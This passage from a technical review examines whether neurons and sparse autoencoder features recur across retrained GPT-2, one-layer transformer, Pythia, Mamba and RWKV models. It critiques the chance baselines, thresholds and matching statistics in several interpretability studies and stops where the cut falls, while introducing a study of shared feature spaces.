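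This pattern could partly result from the baseline. A spiky neuron cannot correlate strongly with a bell-shaped mixture, even in the best possible arrangement. Take a neuron that is either on or off and is on for a share p of tokens. Its correlation with the mixture is highest if it is on exactly where the mixture takes its largest values, and it then equals

φ(z) / √(p(1 − p))

where z is the value that a standard bell curve exceeds with probability p, and φ(z) is the height of the curve there.

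| Share of tokens on which the neuron is on | Highest possible correlation with a bell-shaped mixture |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.58 |
| 1% | 0.27 |
| 0.1% | 0.11 |

A neuron that is active on 1% of tokens therefore has a baseline of at most 0.27. If its best match is 0.80, its excess correlation is at least 0.53, so it must pass the threshold. A neuron that is active on half of tokens, with the same best match, could have a much higher baseline and fail. At equal raw correlation, rarely active neurons therefore pass more easily. Gurnee and colleagues report small excess correlations for neurons that are active very often, and this bias would contribute to that result.

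A spiky activation distribution can lower the correlation a neuron needs to pass, but it cannot create a match by itself. An excess above 0.5 requires an average best correlation above 0.5 before subtracting the baseline, and two rarely active neurons reach that only if they respond to many of the same tokens. If each is active on 1% of tokens, a correlation of 0.5 means they share about half of their active tokens, compared with about 1% for unrelated neurons. If spiky neurons had baselines around 0.1 and the others around 0.3, spiky neurons would need a best correlation above 0.6 and the others above 0.8. Spiky neurons between 0.6 and 0.8 would then pass only because of their shape, while those above 0.8 would pass with either baseline.

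The published figures don't show how many of the 1,253 neurons fall into such a band. Counting them would require baseline correlations broken down by how often neurons are active. Alternatively, the baseline could mix the neurons' sums before the nonlinear function is applied, with the constant chosen so that each mixture is active as often as the neuron it is compared with. The mixtures would then have much of the same skew. Untrained networks would be another control, but the paper's only baseline is the random mixtures.

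### Why shared neurons might be skewed anyway

Gurnee and colleagues offer a substantive explanation for the skew. A neuron that detects one specific thing should be silent on most tokens and strongly active on a few, so an interpretable neuron should have high skew. The appendix to the journal version of their paper gives two reasons to expect such neurons to be the shared ones.

One reason to expect shared neurons comes from earlier work on small networks, in which each of the features that matter most for performance has its own neuron. The same features should matter most in networks trained on the same text, so their dedicated neurons should recur across seeds.

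A probability argument also shows why a neuron that responds to several unrelated things is much less likely to recur in another network. Suppose there are 10,000 features and each neuron responds to two chosen at random. There are about 50 million possible pairs, so only about 1 neuron in 500 would have a counterpart with the same pair among 98,304 candidates. If each neuron responded to a single feature, it would have about ten counterparts. Real networks don't assign features at random, so these figures only illustrate the argument.

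The neurons largely fit this account. After inspecting many of them by hand, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automated tests to measure how much of the variation in a neuron's activation a simple label could explain, such as whether a token contains a digit. The most common type was the unigram neuron, which is active on a particular word or part of a word and occurs mainly in the first two layers. Others respond to the previous token, to position in the passage, to grammatical categories such as plurals, or to topics such as places in Canada. Gurnee and colleagues also found universal neurons for 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet. These are most active on the letter itself and less active on words beginning with it.

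This is good evidence that the matches are real, since two neurons that both respond to places in Canada have more in common than the shape of their activations. It doesn't show how strongly skew and universality are linked. The descriptions are qualitative, and the paper doesn't report how often neurons below the threshold could be interpreted. If many spiky neurons outside the universal group were equally easy to interpret, interpretability would be linked to rare activation, not specifically to being shared. Both explanations of the skew can be true, with single-purpose neurons recurring more often and the baseline exaggerating the difference.

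Gurnee and colleagues also studied the neurons without using activations, by comparing each neuron's outgoing weights with the vectors that the model uses to score possible next words. Some neurons raise the scores of a group of related words, such as years between 1700 and 2050, while others lower them. In all five copies of GPT2-medium, neurons that raise scores become more common after about the middle of the network, and neurons that lower them become more common near the end. Five Pythia models, from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, showed largely the same pattern. The calculation uses no text, so neither shared inputs nor the choice of random mixtures can produce this agreement. But the agreement is in the proportions of neuron types at each depth, so it doesn't show that a given neuron has a counterpart in another model.

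### How the count changes with the threshold

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) applied the same measure to five GPT2-small models at three points during training, using 5 million tokens from the Pile. They also varied the threshold, and their table gives the percentage of neurons that pass, averaged across models.

| Training steps | Excess above 0.4 | Excess above 0.5 | Excess above 0.6 |
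|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 multiplies the share of neurons counted as universal by almost five at 300,000 steps, three-quarters of the way through training. Tripling the training raises the share by only about a fifth at any threshold. The trend over training is the same at all three thresholds, but the size of the share depends largely on which threshold is used. The same networks, with the same baseline, can be reported as having about 5% or about 11% universal neurons.

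The 5.71% from Nandan and colleagues is also higher than the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues found for GPT2-small at the same threshold. One reason could be that Nandan and colleagues score each pair of networks separately, which gives four sets of universal neurons for reference model a, while Gurnee and colleagues average a neuron's excess over the four other networks before applying the threshold. A neuron with excesses of 0.7, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 averages 0.475 and fails the averaged test, but it passes in one of the four pairs. A neuron with 0.9, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.45 passes the averaged test but fails in three of the pairs. Far more neurons lie just below the threshold than just above it, so scoring pairs separately should raise the share.

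Other differences between the studies may contribute. Nandan and colleagues used an earlier training checkpoint, a different sample of text and a twentieth as many tokens. They also don't mention leaving out the marker at the start of each passage. Gurnee and colleagues observed 105 neurons that respond to this marker, and if Nandan and colleagues kept it, such neurons would have higher correlations. The smaller number of tokens probably doesn't matter much by itself, because the idealised chance maximum for 36,864 candidates and 5 million tokens is only about 0.002.

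Over 80% of the neurons that passed the test for universality at one point in training also passed at the next, and in the last two layers the figure was consistently above 90%. If neurons had passed at random, only about 5% would have passed again. The measurement is therefore repeatable, but this adds little evidence that the networks are converging, because each network keeps its own neurons as training continues. A pair that matches at 100,000 steps is likely to still match at 200,000.

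### Switching off the universal neurons

Nandan and colleagues also tested how much universal neurons affect the model's predictions. They set the outputs of all universal neurons to zero and measured the change in predictions using prediction error and KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The predictions changed substantially, but they report minimal change when they did the same to the non-universal neurons as a control. The contrast held at thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, and when they zeroed neurons one layer at a time. Universal neurons in the first layer had by far the largest effect.

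The control result is hard to accept as described. The paper states that the control switched off all the non-universal neurons, which at a threshold of 0.5 make up about 94% of the total, or some 35,000 neurons in GPT2-small. Removing that many should disrupt the model's predictions far more than removing the other 6%. The control may have used a smaller sample, but the paper describes no control group matched in size.

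A fair control would switch off an equal number of non-universal neurons from the same layers, with similar weights and activation frequencies. The weights need matching because Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have large ones, which alone would make switching one off remove a larger contribution than switching off a typical neuron. Setting a neuron to its average activation instead of zero would also help, because it removes the neuron's information about particular tokens without shifting the layer's usual output.

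## SAE features in two one-layer transformers

Only about 1 in 80 neurons in GPT2-medium passed Gurnee and colleagues' test for having a counterpart in retrained copies of the model. One possible reason is that neurons are the wrong unit to compare, because under superposition two networks could share most of their features even if few of their neurons match. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) had tested this idea three months earlier by matching SAE features between two very small language models. Later work on matching SAE features usually starts from its result.

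The Anthropic team trained two transformers, A and B, from different random seeds on the same 100 billion tokens of the Pile. Each has a single layer with 512 neurons. They then trained SAEs of several sizes on each model's neuron activations, with the same settings for both models but different tokens. The main comparison is between A/1 and B/1, two SAEs with 4,096 features each.

### What a median of 0.72 means

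For each feature in A/1, Bricken and colleagues found the feature in B/1 with the highest activation correlation. The median of these correlations is 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the same search between the two models' neurons. They report using 40,960,000 tokens when they introduce the measure for a single feature, and presumably used the same number for the medians.

Bricken and colleagues calculated the median of 0.72 from 3,636 features in A/1. They dropped 168 features that were never active on a sample of 100 million tokens and another 292 that were active on fewer than one token in a million. If the dropped features counted as unmatched, the median would fall to the value now at the 44th percentile.

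Neel Nanda, an outside researcher whose replication appears with the paper, trained an SAE on a different one-layer model and found that more than half of the SAE's features were extremely rare. Nearly all of these had the same encoder weights, and the same direction appeared with other random seeds. When each feature is paired with its best match, one shared direction could supply thousands of apparent matches, which is a good reason to drop these rare features.

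As with GPT-2's rarely active neurons, two features with a correlation of 0.72 share about 72% of their active tokens if both are active equally often and always with the same strength. A feature would also have a correlation of 0.71 with a partner that is active on half of its active tokens and no others.

The second case is realistic because SAEs divide topics more finely as they grow. The SAE with 512 features has one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, while A/1 has three. If A/1 and B/1 divide a topic differently, their features correlate imperfectly even though both models represent the topic. Bricken and colleagues suggest that low correlations could come from this or from the two transformers learning different things.

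### How much the larger pool could add

The neuron median of 0.46 is a poor chance baseline for the features. It could be well above chance, because some neurons may have real counterparts. The chance level is also different for features, because there are eight times as many features as neurons and each feature is active much less often.

The best correlation expected by chance among M candidates over n independent tokens is roughly √(2 ln M / n). Increasing the number of candidates from 512 to 4,096 therefore multiplies it by √(ln 4,096 / ln 512), or about 1.15, whatever the number of tokens. With 40,960,000 independent tokens, it would rise from 0.00055 to 0.00064, a negligible increase.

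Shared text makes the effective sample much smaller. In the worst case, the neuron median of 0.46 is entirely a chance maximum, which would require an effective sample of only about 60 observations. With that sample, the best of 4,096 candidates would reach about 0.53. If the formula's assumptions hold, the larger pool could therefore explain at most about 0.07 of the 0.26 gap between features and neurons, or roughly a quarter.

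Matching the 512-feature SAEs to each other would check the effect of pool size directly, because the pool would be the same size as for neurons, but Bricken and colleagues give the median only for the larger SAEs. The check would be imperfect, since a smaller SAE learns broader features. Picking 512 features of B/1 at random would be a worse check, because about seven in eight features in A/1 would lose their true counterpart.

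### Sparse features and shared text

Features in these SAEs are typically active on one in a thousand to one in a million tokens. Neurons are active much more often. In random examples from one of the paper's tests, the average neuron's activation was zero only 54% of the time.

Chance overlaps on isolated tokens between rare features cannot explain the correlation of 0.72. A feature active on one token in a million has about 41 active tokens in this sample, and if two such features share one active token, their correlation is only about 0.02. But a rare feature's active tokens are often bunched in a few passages, so larger overlaps can occur by chance.

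The shared text is a bigger concern because it can produce near-perfect matches between single-word features in models that have learned nothing. It strengthens matches between dense neurons much less, because a single word accounts for little of their variation.

Bricken and colleagues saw such features when they shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in transformer A and trained an SAE on the result. Many of its features responded to a single token, such as "span" or "nature", and others to seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or computer code. The shuffled model's features had a higher median score than the trained model's in an automated test of how well a short description predicts a feature's activations.

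Bricken and colleagues do not report matching features between shuffled models. A second shuffled transformer could well have its own "span" feature, and the pair would raise the median. The problem may be especially serious in a one-layer model, because Heap and colleagues found that trained transformers differ from randomised ones in having more complex features in deeper layers, and a one-layer model has no deeper layers to examine. It would help to report the median separately for single-token features and for all others, a distinction Bricken and colleagues already drew for their interpretability scores.

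Four features that the paper examines closely provide some evidence against a purely textual explanation. For each feature, the researchers wrote a rule that scores text without using any model. One such rule scores how much more likely a string is in Arabic script than in the training data overall. The table gives each feature's correlation with its match in B/1, with its rule and, where the paper reports it, with the closest neuron in A.

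| Feature in A/1 | Best match in B/1 | Rule based on the text | Closest neuron in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.91 | 0.74 | not given |
| DNA sequences | 0.92 | 0.80 | not given |
| Base64 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Hebrew script | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

Each feature correlates more strongly with its counterpart in the other model than with the rule, so the two features share details that the rule misses. Some of these details may still come from the text. The Arabic feature, for example, usually responds only to the last token of a character that the tokeniser has split, and a feature in an untrained model could do the same. The rules are also crude, and the base64 rule is too broad. Bricken and colleagues chose these features because they were easy to analyse, so their high correlations don't represent the typical feature.

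The low neuron correlations are weak evidence, because most of these neurons are active too often to match a rare feature closely. As the calculation for GPT-2 showed, a unit that is on for 0.1% of tokens cannot correlate above 0.11 with a unit whose activations follow a bell curve. The activations of the neurons here do not follow one exactly.

A random-dictionary null could measure the combined effect of pool size and sparsity. It would replace each feature in B/1 with a random direction in the space of B's 512 neurons, with a cut-off that makes it active as often as the original. Matching A/1 to these 4,096 random features on the same tokens would show how much of the 0.72 depends on B having a trained dictionary.

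A stricter version would use SAEs with fixed random decoder vectors, as Korznikov and colleagues do. On real language models, these SAEs did as well as fully trained ones at reconstructing activations and in tests of interpretability, probing and editing. If two such SAEs, one on each transformer, also reached a median near 0.72, the match could not be due to learned decoder vectors. Showing that the transformers themselves learned the same things would still require a comparison with shuffled models.

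### Do matched features predict the same next token?

Bricken and colleagues also compared how features affect the model's predictions. An active feature raises or lowers the score, or logit, of every possible next token. In a one-layer model this effect is nearly linear, so multiplying a feature's decoder vector by the weight matrices that follow gives the feature's logit weights, one number for each token in the vocabulary. SAE training uses only the activations, not the logit weights, so agreement between two features' logit weights would be separate evidence that they match.

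Paired features agree much less in their logit weights than in their activations. The two Arabic features have an activation correlation of 0.91 but a logit-weight correlation of only 0.23, and the paper's scatter plot shows similar gaps for many other pairs. In the most extreme pair, the activation correlation is 0.98 and the logit-weight correlation is negative. Both of its features respond to "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations, and both predict the full stop that comes next.

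Bricken and colleagues attribute the gap to interference. Each feature affects token scores through a vector of only 128 numbers, far too few to set every token's score independently. Raising the scores of Arabic tokens therefore also slightly shifts the scores of many unrelated tokens, and these shifts differ between the two models. The correlation counts every token equally, including those that would never come next.

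A calculation shows that this could produce the reported figures. Suppose the weights on 50,000 tokens contain unrelated noise in the two models, and 150 of those tokens also have a weight, shared by both models, of ten times the standard deviation of the noise. The correlation is then about 0.23, as for the Arabic pair. If only one token has the shared weight, as with the full stop after "pone", the correlation is about 0.002, and chance could easily make it negative.

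*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) supports this explanation. They trained a small artificial model from two seeds, forcing 100 features through 20 dimensions. The weights that the task needed were positive in both copies, while the interference weights were independent between copies, much as in the 2023 scatter plots. They describe the work as preliminary, and the resemblance was closest when they stopped training early, since longer training gave the interference more structure.

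In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a trained one-layer transformer by measuring how each weight affects the model's predictions. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect barely increased the prediction error, which supports ignoring most of the small disagreements in the 2023 comparison. But large weights can be interference too. For example, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" is to "utions", which never follows it in the training data. A shared large logit weight is therefore good evidence of a common function only if the token it favours occurs in that context.

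### Attribution similarity

Bricken and colleagues' own solution was to count only the tokens that actually come next. At each position, they multiply a feature's activation by its logit weight for the next token in the text:

attribution at position j = f(tⱼ) · v(tⱼ₊₁)

Here f is the feature's activation and v is its logit weight. The measure approximates a feature's effect on the correct token's score, ignoring the final rescaling steps. Computing it at a random sample of positions gives a list of values for each feature, and the correlation between two features' lists is their attribution similarity. The two "pone" features should have high attribution similarity, because both raise the score of a full stop, which is usually the next token.

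They report that attribution similarity "correlates quite highly" with activation similarity and conclude that activation correlation is a good stand-in for both in these models. This removes most of the worry raised by the negative logit-weight correlation, but the evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion. The two measures are partly correlated by construction, because a feature's attribution is zero wherever its activation is zero. Two features that are never active together will score low on both measures, whatever their effects.

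Suppose two rarely active features have identical on-and-off activations, and their weights for the next token have mean μ and standard deviation σ but otherwise vary independently. Their attribution similarity is then about μ² / (μ² + σ²), which is 0.5 if μ and σ are equal. If every matched pair had an attribution similarity half as high as its activation similarity, the two measures would correlate perfectly across pairs even though the features' effects agreed only partly. The level of attribution similarity therefore matters as well as the correlation, but the paper doesn't report its median.

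One suitable null would keep the activations, give each feature in B/1 another feature's logit weights, and recalculate the similarity. The ablation tests in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) include a related control that permutes the matches.

Reporting the median attribution similarity would also help with the problem of shared text. In a shuffled transformer, a feature's effects on the output are arbitrary. When a language model guessed from a feature's description which tokens the feature promotes, it was right 74% of the time for the trained transformer and 50%, the chance level, for the shuffled one. Two "span" features from shuffled models could correlate at nearly 1 in activation, but the attribution similarity of many such pairs should average near zero. A high median attribution similarity between A/1 and B/1 would be better evidence that the transformers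 had learned the same things than the activation correlation of 0.72.

### Baselines in later studies

Bricken and colleagues call feature similarity between models that differ only in random seed "the most minimal version of universality one could hope for". As broader evidence, they cite similar units in earlier work, including base64, hexadecimal and all-caps neurons in one-layer models with a different activation function. These resemblances are suggestive, but without a systematic search there is no match rate to compare with chance.

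Later studies added some of the missing baselines. A study comparing a transformer with Mamba used the random-SAE baseline described earlier. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared its scores with those of random feature pairings. It also trained SAEs on a language model whose weights were random except for the learned word vectors.

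The 2023 comparison also didn't measure how well features match between two SAEs trained on the same transformer, which would have given an upper reference for the match between different transformers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) changed only the SAE's random seed and found that just 30% of features were shared for a large SAE on Llama 3 8B. Some of the mismatch between A/1 and B/1 could therefore come from the SAEs and not the transformers.

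## SAE features in a Transformer and a Mamba model

Wang and colleagues compared two networks of different designs, which made matching harder, and included the chance baseline and upper references that the 2023 comparison lacked. Pythia-160M is a 12-layer transformer, which uses attention to take information directly from any earlier token. Mamba-130M is a 24-layer state-space model, which keeps a summary of the earlier text in a fixed-size state and updates it at every token. Both models use the same tokeniser, were trained on the Pile, and represent a token as a vector of 768 numbers.

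### One search through 590,000 candidates

Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the output of each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24 layers. They ran 1 million tokens from SlimPajama, another large text collection, through both models. For each of Pythia's 294,912 features, they kept the highest activation correlation with any of the 589,824 features across all Mamba layers. The table gives the mean of these highest correlations, with the baselines and skylines.

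| Units compared | Mean best correlation |
|---|---|
| Pythia neurons with a random baseline | 0.078 |
| Pythia features with a random SAE | above 0.196 less than 1% of the time |
| Pythia neurons with Mamba neurons | 0.291 |
| Pythia features with Mamba features | 0.681 |
| Pythia features with those of a Pythia trained from another seed | 0.725 |
| Pythia features with those of another SAE on the same Pythia | 0.806 |

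More than 55% of Pythia's features have a match in Mamba above 0.7, and more than 25% have one above 0.95. Fewer than 15% of neurons have a match above 0.4. Mamba has no exact counterpart to a transformer's neurons, so the neuron comparison uses the outputs of a nonlinear function inside each Mamba block.

The skylines show that most of the drop in similarity occurs before the architecture changes. Retraining only the SAE lowers the mean similarity from a possible 1 to 0.806. Retraining Pythia as well lowers it by another 0.081, and replacing the second Pythia with Mamba lowers it by a further 0.044.

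### How the random SAE works

Wang and colleagues say a chance baseline is needed because the highest of many correlations is biased upwards, and properties of SAEs such as sparsity can raise it further. For this baseline, they searched the random SAE described earlier for the best match to each Pythia feature. That SAE has as many features as the Mamba SAE and is equally sparse.

They repeated this 16 times, fitted a normal curve to the 16 means and calculated that fewer than 1% of random SAEs would have a mean above 0.196. Sixteen repetitions are too few to measure a 1% chance directly, so this threshold depends on the normal curve, but that hardly matters because the real mean, 0.681, is far above it. The paper doesn't give the typical random mean, but it is probably not far below 0.196, because an average over so many features should vary little between repetitions.

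It is less clear whether the random search covered as many candidates as the real one, because Wang and colleagues describe a single random SAE and don't specify whether the search ran over 24 of them. Gröger and colleagues require a null to take the same maximum as the reported score, including the maximum over layers. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) does this by shuffling the inputs and then taking the maximum over all pairs of layers. If the random search had only 24,576 candidates, the formula for chance maxima suggests that the full pool would raise the random score from 0.196 to about 0.22, still far below the real score of 0.681.

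Wang and colleagues' 2024 preprint used neurons as its baseline, without a random SAE, and reported almost no sign of similarity between the two models' neurons. The published version added the random SAE, which scored 0.078. Neurons scored 0.291, so they also match clearly better than chance, although their margin over the random SAE is less than half that of the features.

### Why chance gives 0.196 and not 0.005

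By the idealised formula for chance maxima, the best chance correlation for this search would be

√(2 ln 589,824 / 1,000,000) ≈ 0.005

The random SAE reaches 0.196, almost 40 times the value the formula gives. The formula would give 0.196 only if the million tokens were equivalent to about 700 independent ones.

The difference arises because the random SAE takes Mamba's real activations on the same text as input. Mamba's vectors for the word "the" are similar to one another, so a random feature that is active on one occurrence of "the" tends to be active on others. It will then overlap with any Pythia feature that responds to "the", even though its direction is arbitrary. Such overlaps raise the correlation more when features are sparse. If two features are each active on 1,000 tokens, always with the same strength, their correlation is 0.196 when they share about 196 of those tokens, whereas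 unrelated features would share one on average.

The 0.196 therefore includes sampling noise, sparsity and much of the similarity that comes from running any two models on the same text. Nulls that leave out the search for the best match and the shared text are far lower. *SharedSAE* (2026), which compares features across language models, swaps features with others that are active about equally often, so each feature has one arbitrary partner instead of the best of many. It puts the chance correlation at about 0. Against that null, all of the 0.681 would look like real correspondence.

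A more demanding baseline would allow some training. Besides the SAEs with fixed random decoder vectors, Korznikov and colleagues tested two partly random designs that could serve as this baseline. In one, the decoder vectors could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In the other, the encoder stayed random, and the SAE learned only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

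### A similar comparison without a baseline

A later study of the same two model families shows how hard it is to interpret a match rate without a chance baseline. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, matched 12,288 features from Mamba-130M to 32,768 features from the smaller Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is. They report that 99.98% of Mamba's features are aligned with a Pythia feature, meaning that their best match has a Jaccard similarity above 0.35.

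The best matches for all 12,288 features have Jaccard similarities between 0.234 and 0.412. Nagaraj and colleagues chose their cut-offs to fit this range and acknowledge that they had no null distribution. Two unrelated features that are each active on a share p of tokens have an expected similarity of p / (2 − p). This is 0.33 when p is 50%, and it covers the whole observed range when p is between 38% and 58%. Features active this often would be unusual for an SAE, but Nagaraj and colleagues count any activation above zero and don't report how often features are active.

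The top of the range is also suspiciously low. For features that are simply on or off and equally common, the correlation of 0.95 that a quarter of Pythia-160M's features reach corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of about 0.9. No feature here reaches half that value. The 99.98% is therefore not evidence that the models share features. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that future work use random pairs of features as a null, but that would be too lenient a baseline for best matches. A random SAE with the same number of features, active equally often, would be a fairer comparison.

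### Features for single words and common phrases

Comparison with a random SAE doesn't control for the single-word features that SAE training tends to produce. Wang and colleagues found that most feature pairs with correlations close to 1 are of this kind and respond to individual tokens such as prefixes, punctuation marks and digits, so the closest matches reveal the least about what the models have learned.

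The paper doesn't report what share of features respond to single tokens. For a widely used set of GPT-2 small SAEs, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) estimate in *Tokenized SAEs* that 35% to 45% of the features mainly reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs of tokens. Their explanation is that the last few tokens largely determine the model's activation vector, even in deep layers, and that short phrases recur far more often in the training text than any longer pattern. Neither reason depends on attention, so the same could happen in Mamba.

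If these shares applied to Pythia, they would allow very different readings of the 0.681:

- Suppose 40% of features respond to single tokens and all of them match perfectly. The other 60% then still average 0.47, well above the random SAE.
- Suppose 70% of features track common pairs of tokens and match at an average of 0.89. The other 30% then average about 0.20, no better than the random SAE.

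The published averages can't distinguish between these cases. Reporting separate means for features that a short phrase can predict and for all other features would settle the question, as would training SAEs on randomised versions of both models.

In Wang and colleagues' results, correlations fall steadily from Pythia's early layers to its late ones, which fits the idea that simple features account for much of the matching. The depths of the matched features also provide some evidence of real correspondence. Features in layer 3 of Pythia tend to match features around layer 6 of Mamba, and those in layer 9 tend to match features around layer 18. As with GPT-2's neurons, chance would not produce this pattern, but the shared text could if both models combine neighbouring tokens at similar relative depths.

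### Several features with the same match

Features are especially likely to share a partner in this search because each layer adds its output to the same running vector, so a feature can persist from one layer to the next. If SAEs on all 12 Pythia layers contain a feature for commas, it counts 12 times in the mean, and all 12 copies may have the same partner. There are therefore fewer than 294,912 distinct features, and persistent ones have more weight in the mean than those found in a single layer.

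Within a single layer of one model, letting features share a match seems to matter little. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared SAEs trained from different seeds and found that best match and one-to-one matching gave nearly the same set of matched features, with an overlap of 0.978 out of 1. It used decoder cosines and didn't cover copies of a feature in neighbouring layers. Wang and colleagues could have addressed shared matches by counting the distinct Mamba features among the matches, or by keeping only pairs in which each feature is the other's best match.

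### A baseline for the mean but not for each feature

The comparison with the random SAE shows that the mean of 0.681 is not due to chance, but it doesn't identify which features have a real counterpart. Wang and colleagues plot the distribution of random matches without comparing each feature's match with its own chance level, which depends on how often the feature is active.

This matters most for rare features, which can reach a high correlation by sharing a single token. If each feature were active on only one of the million tokens, a search this large would find a perfect match by chance almost half the time. Wang and colleagues used far fewer tokens than Bricken and colleagues and don't mention dropping the rarest features.

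Matching the sparsity of the random SAE solves only part of this problem, because it fixes how many features are active on each token but not how often each feature is active. A trained SAE may have a few very common features and many rare ones, while a random SAE spreads its activity differently. A per-feature null would compare each Pythia feature with random features that are active as often as its candidate matches from the trained SAE.

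The mean baseline may also roughly mark a boundary for individual features. GPT-4o rated whether each feature had a consistent meaning, and its ratings changed sharply at a correlation of about 0.2. The researchers inspected features below that level and found no discernible theme in most of them, which would be expected if features below the baseline were mostly noise. But GPT-4o's ratings explained only 17% of the variation in human ratings of 32 features, so the boundary is approximate.

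### Reverse matching and larger models

Searching in the opposite direction, from each Mamba feature to its best match in Pythia, raises the mean from 0.68 to 0.74. Pythia has half as many features, so a larger pool of candidates doesn't explain the increase. The high reverse mean also limits how much Pythia's features can share the same matches. If they had all matched a small fraction of Mamba's features, most Mamba features would have no good match and the reverse mean would be low.

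Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to Mamba's larger share of simple features. Mamba's first five layers mostly match Pythia's first two. Their results for RWKV, a model that combines ideas from transformers and recurrent networks, support this explanation.

| Features from | Best match in | Mean best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | Pythia | 0.74 |
| Mamba | RWKV | 0.71 |
| Pythia | Mamba | 0.68 |
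| Pythia | RWKV | 0.61 |
| RWKV | Mamba | 0.55 |
| RWKV | Pythia | 0.49 |

The score depends more on which model supplies the features than on which model is searched for matches. Mamba's features have good matches in both other models, while RWKV's have poorer ones in both. The mean best correlation therefore partly measures how simple or cleanly learned one model's features are, so it cannot be read as a distance between two architectures.

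The appendix also varies the text, the SAEs and the size of the models, always matching from Pythia.

| Setting | Mamba | Another Pythia | Another SAE on the same Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| Weaker sparsity penalty | 0.673 | 0.717 | 0.800 |
| Stronger sparsity penalty | 0.720 | 0.766 | 0.833 |
| Twice as many features | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.795 |
| SAEs that keep a fixed number of activations | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 |
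| Computer code | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 |
| OpenWebText | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 |

The order of the three comparisons never changes, and Mamba's score is always within 0.06 of the second Pythia's. The absolute scores are less stable, since a stronger sparsity penalty alone raises the main score by about 0.04, as much as the gap between Mamba and the second Pythia.

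The score rises to 0.792 in the larger models, which could mean that bigger models agree more. A larger pool of candidates would explain little of the rise, because ten times as many candidates would raise the idealised chance maximum by only about 8%. The appendix plots the random baseline for these models but doesn't give its value. The score could also rise without any increase in shared learning if the SAEs on the larger models are sparser or devote more features to common phrases.

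### Using the seed skyline to cancel complexity

Wang and colleagues noticed that a feature with a low correlation can still have a counterpart, because two features can respond to the same theme but weight its examples differently. For example, one pair with a correlation below 0.4 responds to books, treatises and other intellectual works in both models. Features that GPT-4o rated as simpler, on a complexity scale from 1 to 4, tended to match better. These ratings are also a rough measure, explaining 29% of the variation in human scores for 64 features.

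To remove the effect of complexity, they subtract each feature's seed skyline from its score:

difference = best correlation in Mamba − best correlation in the other Pythia

If complexity lowers both correlations equally, the difference between them isolates the effect of the architecture. This difference lies between −0.23 and 0.07 for 90% of features. For more than 60%, it is within 0.05 of zero, and the researchers conclude that these features are consistently present in both architectures.

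That conclusion is too strong, because the subtraction also cancels everything else the two comparisons share. A noisy feature with a best match of 0.15 in both models has a difference of zero, although it has no real counterpart in either. A feature for the word "in" that matches at 0.98 in both also has a difference of zero, even if SAEs on untrained models would have matched equally well. A difference near zero shows that changing the architecture reduced the match no more than changing the seed did. To count as present in both architectures, a feature should also exceed its chance baseline in each comparison.

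The subtraction also slightly favours Mamba, because Mamba has twice as many candidate features as the second Pythia and twice as many layers in which to find the right depth. The true effect of changing the architecture may therefore be somewhat larger than 0.044.

An average over all layers can also hide where the architectures differ. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) compared Mamba with four transformers, using a whole-layer measure of whether the same inputs lie close together in both models. Three-quarters of the way through the networks, pairs that included Mamba agreed almost as well as pairs of transformers. At the final layer, the Mamba pairs scored 0.230 and the transformer pairs 0.388, though even the weakest Mamba pair scored at least 35 times the chance level. Wang and colleagues let a feature from Pythia's last layer match a feature from any layer of Mamba, so their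 search could miss such a difference.

The researchers could not identify any feature that belongs to only one architecture, because a low match score could mean either that a feature has no counterpart or that its theme is complex. They did find a difference in how the models complete repeated sequences. When a sequence such as "A B" appears earlier in a text and "A" appears again, both models predict "B". To find where Mamba stores this information, the researchers replaced its internal state, one layer at a time, with the state from a text that had a different token in place of "B". In layer 17, this lowered the correct token's score by 8 to 10 points. In every other layer, the score changed by at most slightly more than 2 points.

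An untrained model would not make this prediction, so shared text alone cannot explain the resemblance. But Mamba writes the information about "B" into its state one token after "B". Activation correlation compares the two models at the same token, so it would miss a counterpart that becomes active one position later. Repeating the search with one model's activations shifted by one token would show whether this offset causes some of the low scores.

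## Claims of a shared feature space across language models

Wang and colleagues matched features one at a time. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (first released in 2024), Lan, Torr and colleagues test whether two models arrange their features in the same way, so that features close together in one model have partners close together in the other. They hypothesise that the decoder vectors of two models' SAEs roughly line up after a rotation or a similar transformation, even if the SAEs don't learn exactly the same features. If so, techniques such as steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations, might transfer between models.

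### From matched pairs to a shared arrangement

Separately trained models use different coordinates, and their decoder vectors may not even have the same length. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, represents a token with 2,304 numbers, while the larger Gemma-2-9B uses 3,584. Lan and colleagues therefore pair features by their activations first and only then compare the decoder vectors:

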